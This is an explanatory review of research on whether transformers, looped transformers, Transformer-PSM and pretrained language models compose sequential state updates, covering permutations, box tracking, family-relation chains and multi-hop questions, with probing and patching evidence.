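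Another drawback of the upward movement is that if the model completes a state in pass 7, the earlier passes at later positions can't use it and have to work from the original updates again. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a man who goes fishing and drives to "the bank". A model first took this to mean a river bank, then said he would probably find a cash machine there. Their explanation is that the right meaning was available only in deeper layers, while the early layers at later words still linked "bank" with money. They add that newer models make this particular mistake much less often.

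They also claim that full state tracking requires step-by-step computation during training, but GDN is a counterexample for machines with finitely many states. It can train on all positions in parallel, and earlier work cited in the StateBench paper proves that GDN with β up to 2 can solve the word problem of any finite group. Its layers pass the memory along the sequence, so the state doesn't have to move up through the layers.

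### What trained loops learn

In practice, looped transformers don't necessarily learn to double the distance they look back with each pass. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on permutations of four objects, the models solved only one or two more states per pass. Sharing weights may make doubling harder to learn, because a scan has to look back 1 place in the first pass, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, using the same attention weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction avoids this problem by switching off half of the remaining positions after each pass, but this uses most of the layers in its block. Looking back one place in every pass is much simpler, which may be why the trained models use a slower method.

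*The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) proposes a different kind of network, which learns rules about which elements cannot be adjacent and then runs until its state breaks none of them. The rules apply at any length, and the network can run longer on longer inputs. After training on strings of at most 40 permutations, it tracked permutations exactly on strings of 1,000, whereas the transformers in the comparison tracked none of those strings exactly.

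He and Wu's result for their own network is impressive, but their comparison is weak evidence of how badly transformers fail. They are promoting a rival method, and requiring exact answers is a harsh standard for strings this long. If a string counts as correct only when every state is right, a model with 99% accuracy at each position and independent errors would get about one string in 23,000 right.

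### Building the scan in

Yau and colleagues built a scan into a network, Transformer-PSM (PSM stands for "prefix-scannable model"). It contains two small transformers. The first takes the vectors for two neighbouring windows and returns a vector for the merged window. The second combines the vector for all earlier updates with the current update and outputs the state. A fixed program selects which windows to merge, following Blelloch's two sweeps during training.

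When updates arrive one at a time, the program keeps a few finished blocks and merges two whenever they have the same length, much like carrying a digit in binary addition. After seven updates of the cup example, it holds

- a0a1a2a3 = r²f
- a4a5 = r²f
- a6 = f

The product of these blocks is f, which is s_6. The eighth update, r, first merges with a6 to give fr = r²f. That block merges with a4a5 to give e, and e merges with a0a1a2a3 to give r²f, which is s_7. The number of stored blocks grows logarithmically with sequence length, and each new update requires about one merge on average.

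For S5, both transformers in the model had one layer with a single attention head. Yau and colleagues trained the model on sequences of 4 to 18 permutations, with 100,000 sequences per length, and tested it on sequences of up to 180. They report a low error rate even on sequences of more than 160 permutations. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 and a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters the same way. Both did far worse on long sequences, though Mamba did slightly better than GPT-2.

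Building in the scan provides all three things that an ordinary transformer lacks on longer sequences. The program finds the right windows, so no attention head has to learn a new distance. The same small transformer performs every merge, so it is trained on every round. The program also runs more rounds for longer sequences.

At the 18th update, for example, the model has to combine the 17 earlier ones, which it holds in blocks of 16 and 1. At the 180th, it has to combine 179, in blocks of 128, 32, 16, 2 and 1. Blocks of 32 and 128 are new to the model, but the product of any block is still one of the same 120 permutations. If the model represents products the same way for short and long blocks, it can merge long blocks as it merges short ones. A 12-layer GPT-2 has enough layers for the eight rounds of merging that 180 updates require, but 18 updates require only five.

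Training still has to produce a reliable merge. Yau and colleagues do not force the learned operation to be associative, but the program always groups the updates in the same way, which avoids a mismatch between training and use. Small errors could build up over more rounds, but the low error rate at length 180 suggests that they mostly don't.

Transformer-PSM has all three built-in features, so the experiment doesn't show which matters most. Looped transformers share weights and can run extra passes, but they have to learn which positions to merge. Their slower progress on permutations suggests that building in the merge positions is important, although the training setups differ too much for a reliable comparison. Testing the fixed program with separate merge weights for each round would show how much weight sharing contributes.

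A larger Transformer-PSM also came close to GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Yau and colleagues measured a perplexity of 22.45 for their model and 22.28 for GPT-2 (lower is better). But this version processed text in chunks of 256 tokens. If its inputs were 512 tokens long, like GPT-2's, each contained only two chunks, so the scan had almost nothing to merge. With chunks of 32 tokens, which would give the scan more to merge, perplexity rose to 24.12.

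## Do pretrained language models compose updates this way in ordinary text?

There is little evidence that they do. Studies of the internal workings of pretrained models on short texts about boxes and their contents suggest that the models collect the relevant mentions at the end of the text instead of building up the state in steps. But the texts name every object that moves, so a model can often answer correctly without composing updates. Swaps would be a better test, but nobody seems to have traced them through the layers of a model that wasn't first trained on the task.

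### Boxes whose contents change

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B without fine-tuning them. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, lists up to 12 changes and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box. In one example, Box 1 starts with a peach. The changes are to put a watch into Box 1, remove a jar from Box 2 and move an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple.

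Tang and colleagues first tested whether the models track the contents of all the boxes as they process the text. They trained separate linear probes for each layer on the activations at the last token, "the". A "global" probe for each of 100 objects predicts which box holds that object, if any. A "local" probe predicts only whether the object is in the queried box. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes on CodeLlama stayed below 30% accuracy, where guessing gives about 12%. The local probes came close to 90%, where guessing gives about 50%. They conclude that the model does not hold the full state of the boxes at that point, and gathers information about one box once the query identifies it.

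The 90% figure overstates how well the local probes work. If a box holds one of ten mentioned objects, a probe that always predicts "absent" is right 90% of the time. By the stricter measures in an appendix, the local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were present. These results are far better than chance, but well short of recovering the full contents of the box.

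The models themselves were often wrong too. When a box had changed one to seven times, CodeLlama listed its exact contents in only 2.4% to 28.5% of cases, even with empty boxes excluded. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 26% to 56% of cases. With two solved examples in the prompt, it reached 57% to 91%, but the probing experiments used prompts without examples, so we know less about how these models process boxes when they perform well.

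### Do earlier states appear in earlier layers?

A model has no information about which box matters until the final sentence, but it could apply the changes to that box one at a time across successive layers at the last token. In the example, the last token's representation would then encode only the peach at an early layer, the peach and the watch at a later layer, and all three objects at a still later one.

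Tang and colleagues trained local probes for each of these earlier states, again at the last token, and tested them only on examples the model had answered correctly. If the model worked through the changes in order, the probes for earlier states should do best in earlier layers. This didn't happen in either CodeLlama or Llama-3.1-70B, regardless of how many changes affected the box. Earlier states were about as readable as we would expect from the objects they share with the final state, and in roughly the same layers. The researchers infer that the models process all the changes in parallel at the last token.

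The failed probes for earlier states are good evidence against these models applying one change per layer at that token, but they don't rule out a scan. In a scan, the last position holds only the products of recent updates until the final round, so the same probes would fail there too.

The low accuracy of the global probes is stronger evidence against a scan. If the model had merged the changes for all the boxes, the last token should contain every object's location. But a model might also merge changes at earlier positions and pass on only what the question requires.

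The researchers also looked for states at earlier positions, but the results were less conclusive. They trained probes at the box number in each sentence about a change to read what the box contained by that point. On CodeLlama, the probes found 29% of the objects, and only 13% of the objects they reported were actually in the box. On Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. However, they trained these probes only on the last layer, where a position's vector mainly serves to predict the next word. A partial result could have been present in the middle layers and gone by the last.

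The probes also looked for finished states rather than the combined effects of consecutive updates (window products). If the text says to put the watch into Box 1 and then move the apple out of it, the combined effect on Box 1 is "watch in, apple out", whatever else the box contains. A probe for this combined effect, trained on the model's activations at the second sentence, would directly test whether the model merges neighbouring changes.

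### Looking up mentions

Tang and colleagues traced how the model finds the answer when a sentence puts an object into a box. In early layers, attention heads at the box number collect information about the object in the same sentence. In middle layers, the box number in the question attends to its earlier occurrence and retrieves the object's position in the text, and the last token then retrieves that position from the box number in the question. In later layers, heads at the last token use the position to find the object and copy its name.

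This lookup takes many layers, but it doesn't depend on the result of any earlier change, so the model can look up several sentences at once. It doesn't always combine the results well. After a single "put", CodeLlama usually named either the original contents or the new object but rarely both, and listed the exact contents only about 19% of the time.

The models handle a removal by tagging the removed object's token, which makes the object less likely in the answer whichever box the question is about. If the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, CodeLlama wrongly omits it from Box 3's contents in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B does so in 49%.

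The tags also provide the closest thing to a test for window products. Probes could read a removal tag only within the sentence that describes the removal, and later sentences did not accumulate the tags of earlier ones. A model that merged neighbouring changes would have to carry earlier removals into later sentences, so the result is evidence against merging, at least for removals.

### Does this contradict the permutation results?

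It doesn't have to, because the two studies differ in almost every way that matters for composition:

| | Li and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the task | 20 passes over 900,000 sequences | None |
| Updates | Usually one token per permutation | Sentences that name objects and boxes |
| Required answer | The state after every update | The contents of one box, at the end |
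| Information that decides the answer | Every update, in order | Usually the last mention of each object |
| Number of updates | 100 | At most 12 |

Tang and colleagues suspect that the main reason is that the text names objects. An instruction to move the apple to Box 1 makes its earlier locations irrelevant. Each change therefore either sets the apple's location, like overwriting a variable, or leaves it alone. The model only has to find the last change that names the apple, however many changes there are.

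Swaps don't allow this. Suppose cups A, B and C start in places 1, 2 and 3, and a text swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Cup A ends up in place 3, although no swap mentions A. In the last sentence that mentions place 3, its new cup comes from place 2, and which cup that is depends on the first swap.

The box task that Fagnou and colleagues used is an intermediate case. Its instructions say to move "the contents of Box H" without naming them. Their models, trained from scratch, became more accurate with each added layer. This fits the idea that the results depend on whether the contents are named, although the training also differed.

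Order still matters when a text names its objects. Tang and colleagues tested this with texts in which an object is removed from one box and then put into another. CodeLlama wrongly left the object out in 62% of cases, while Llama-3.1-70B did so in 1%. The larger model therefore takes the order of the changes into account, but it could do this either by composing them or by giving priority to the last mention.

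What a model is trained to predict probably matters too. Li and colleagues trained their model to predict the complete state at every position. Predicting ordinary text rarely requires knowing where everything is, so pretraining provides a weaker training signal for computing the complete state in advance.

### Longer chains of family relations

Family relations are closer to permutations, because a text can describe them without mentioning the answer. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses stories with chains of 2 to 10 relations. In one, Juan is the brother of the brother of the son of the son of Kenneth's wife, and the model has to work out that he is Kenneth's grandson.

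A model could merge these relations in pairs. A wife's son is a son and a son's brother is also a son, which leaves son, son and brother. A son's son is a grandson, and a grandson's brother is a grandson, so the five relations take three rounds, as in a scan. But a model could take a shortcut here too, because the last relation gives Juan's gender and counting the steps between generations places him two generations below Kenneth. Counting isn't always enough, since a father's brother and a brother's father are both one generation up, but the first is an uncle and the second is a father.

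The researchers tested pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families with up to 14 billion parameters. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's activations to show which word the model would produce from there. In every model, words for family relations became highly probable about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains, but stayed low. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

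We would expect this if the larger models needed more steps for longer chains, but it doesn't show how they take those steps. Going from 2 to 10 relations increases the number of rounds from one to four if a model merges in pairs, and the number of steps from one to nine if it adds one relation at a time. Curth and colleagues do not estimate a growth rate. A model may also be less confident in its answer to a harder question, and the right word might then take longer to overtake the other candidates even without extra steps.

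They also changed one relation in a story and patched activations to trace the effect. In longer stories, information about the changed relation generally moved to other positions at earlier layers than in shorter ones. It also tended to reach the final token earlier, whereas both a scan and a step-by-step method would finish later on longer chains. The earlier arrival at the final token did not recur in a second set of stories with more varied relations. These experiments used about 30 examples per setting, including ones the model answered wrongly, as long as the change affected its prediction.

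Curth and colleagues describe the evidence for pretrained models as limited, but it partly conflicts with a study by Csordás and colleagues (2025), who found no sign that models use later layers to combine partial results when a question needs more steps. They averaged their measurements over all the tokens of longer answers, which could have hidden differences that show up in single-word answers.

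#### What fine-tuning changes

The clearest dependence on chain length appeared only after fine-tuning. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which trained small additions to the attention weights and left everything else fixed.

| | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the answer appears | Later for longer chains, especially in larger models | About the same for all chains |
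| Movement of information between tokens | Over many more layers, and over more layers for longer chains | Over about as many layers as before, but more for longer chains |
| Chains of 11 to 15 relations | Worse | Still good |
| General language ability | Lost | Kept |

In the fully trained models, information about early relations passed through the positions of later ones, and the final position took in the relations in reverse order. A scan would produce this order because the window at the last position grows backwards, but so would a model that worked back through the story one relation at a time.

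LoRA's success on longer chains may be less impressive than it looks, because the generator allows only three generations. Long stories therefore contain more sibling relations, which usually leave the answer unchanged.

Full training on a narrow task changed which layers GPT-2 and Pythia used for that task and destroyed their ability to handle ordinary text. In the permutation experiments, Li and colleagues also trained mostly Pythia models, using only permutations. The scan-like pattern they found could therefore come from that training rather than from how the pretrained models already processed text.

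### Questions that chain several facts

Researchers have also traced how models answer questions that depend on facts stored in their weights. "What is the capital of the country where the author of *Emma* was born?" takes three steps, or *hops*: from the book to Jane Austen, from Austen to England, and from England to London. Austen and England are the *bridge entities*. If a model takes the hops in order, the bridge entities should appear in earlier layers than the answer.

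Pretrained language models often do this with two hops. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds strong signs of the bridge entity by layer 5, after which the answer becomes more probable. But two hops aren't enough to distinguish a scan from a step-by-step method.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions of up to four hops in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B. They copied activations into a second prompt that leads the model to name the entity they represent. For questions that Llama 3-8B answered correctly, these were the average layers at which an entity first became readable:

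| Hops | First bridge entity, where the question names its subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-hop questions, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity. The researchers attribute this to broad recall, in which early layers bring up many facts that fit the wording and later attention layers pick out the relevant ones. For example, the end of the question alone might suggest a few likely capitals.

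It's less clear that the early answer matters. Disturbing early activations near the end of the question changed Llama 3-8B's answer much less than disturbing those at the subject. In the weaker GPT-J, the end of the question mattered more.

The early answer isn't evidence of a scan either. To merge "author of" with "country of birth" before knowing the book, a model would need a map with an entry for every book it might encounter. Knowledge questions are therefore poorly suited to a scan, and not finding one there is little evidence about whether models use one for swaps.

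### Swaps without fine-tuning

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested swaps directly, but looked only at the answers. In one task, three people in a line change places, and the model has to say whether one of them stands to the left or right of another. In the other, three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, and exchange what they hold. Llama 3 70B got these scores without an instruction to reason in writing:

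| Swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 100% | 82% | 54% | 34% | 56% | 66% | 50% |
| What someone holds | 100% | 100% | 58% | 38% | 38% | 32% | 33% |

Each score comes from 50 examples, so it can easily be off by ten points. Still, the model scored near chance after two or three swaps. Its 80 layers are enough to apply three swaps even by the slowest method, so a lack of depth doesn't explain the low scores. When told to write out its reasoning, the model scored 72% to 90% on the first task for one to ten swaps.

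Without that instruction, GPT-4o scored at least 96% on the first task for one to ten swaps. We can't conclude that it composed ten swaps in a single pass, because Rezaee and colleagues extracted the answer from the model's output, which may have included intermediate steps.

Variable reassignments in code raise the same problem. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) took a transformer trained to simulate Python programs and tested it on code that repeatedly permutes the values of five variables. The model writes out all the values after every line, so it only has to apply one permutation at a time, and the test doesn't show that it can compose updates across layers. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, mainly because it wrote down the wrong next line of the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 lines.

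One recent experiment suggests that some pretrained models carry a running state through a text. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) mainly studied how models count long rows of identical items. When they replaced open-weight models' internal states at the last few items with those from another row, the models continued from the other row's count. The same edit also changed the tracked state in an object-tracking task.

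By contrast, probes of the box models found no complete record of the situation. But the edit shows only that the last few positions carry information about what came before, not how the model combined the updates to produce it. The swap results for pretrained models come from their answers alone, and the evidence for scan-like merging comes from models trained on permutations. The idea that a language model uses a scan to follow swaps in a story is therefore an extrapolation from the permutation-trained models.
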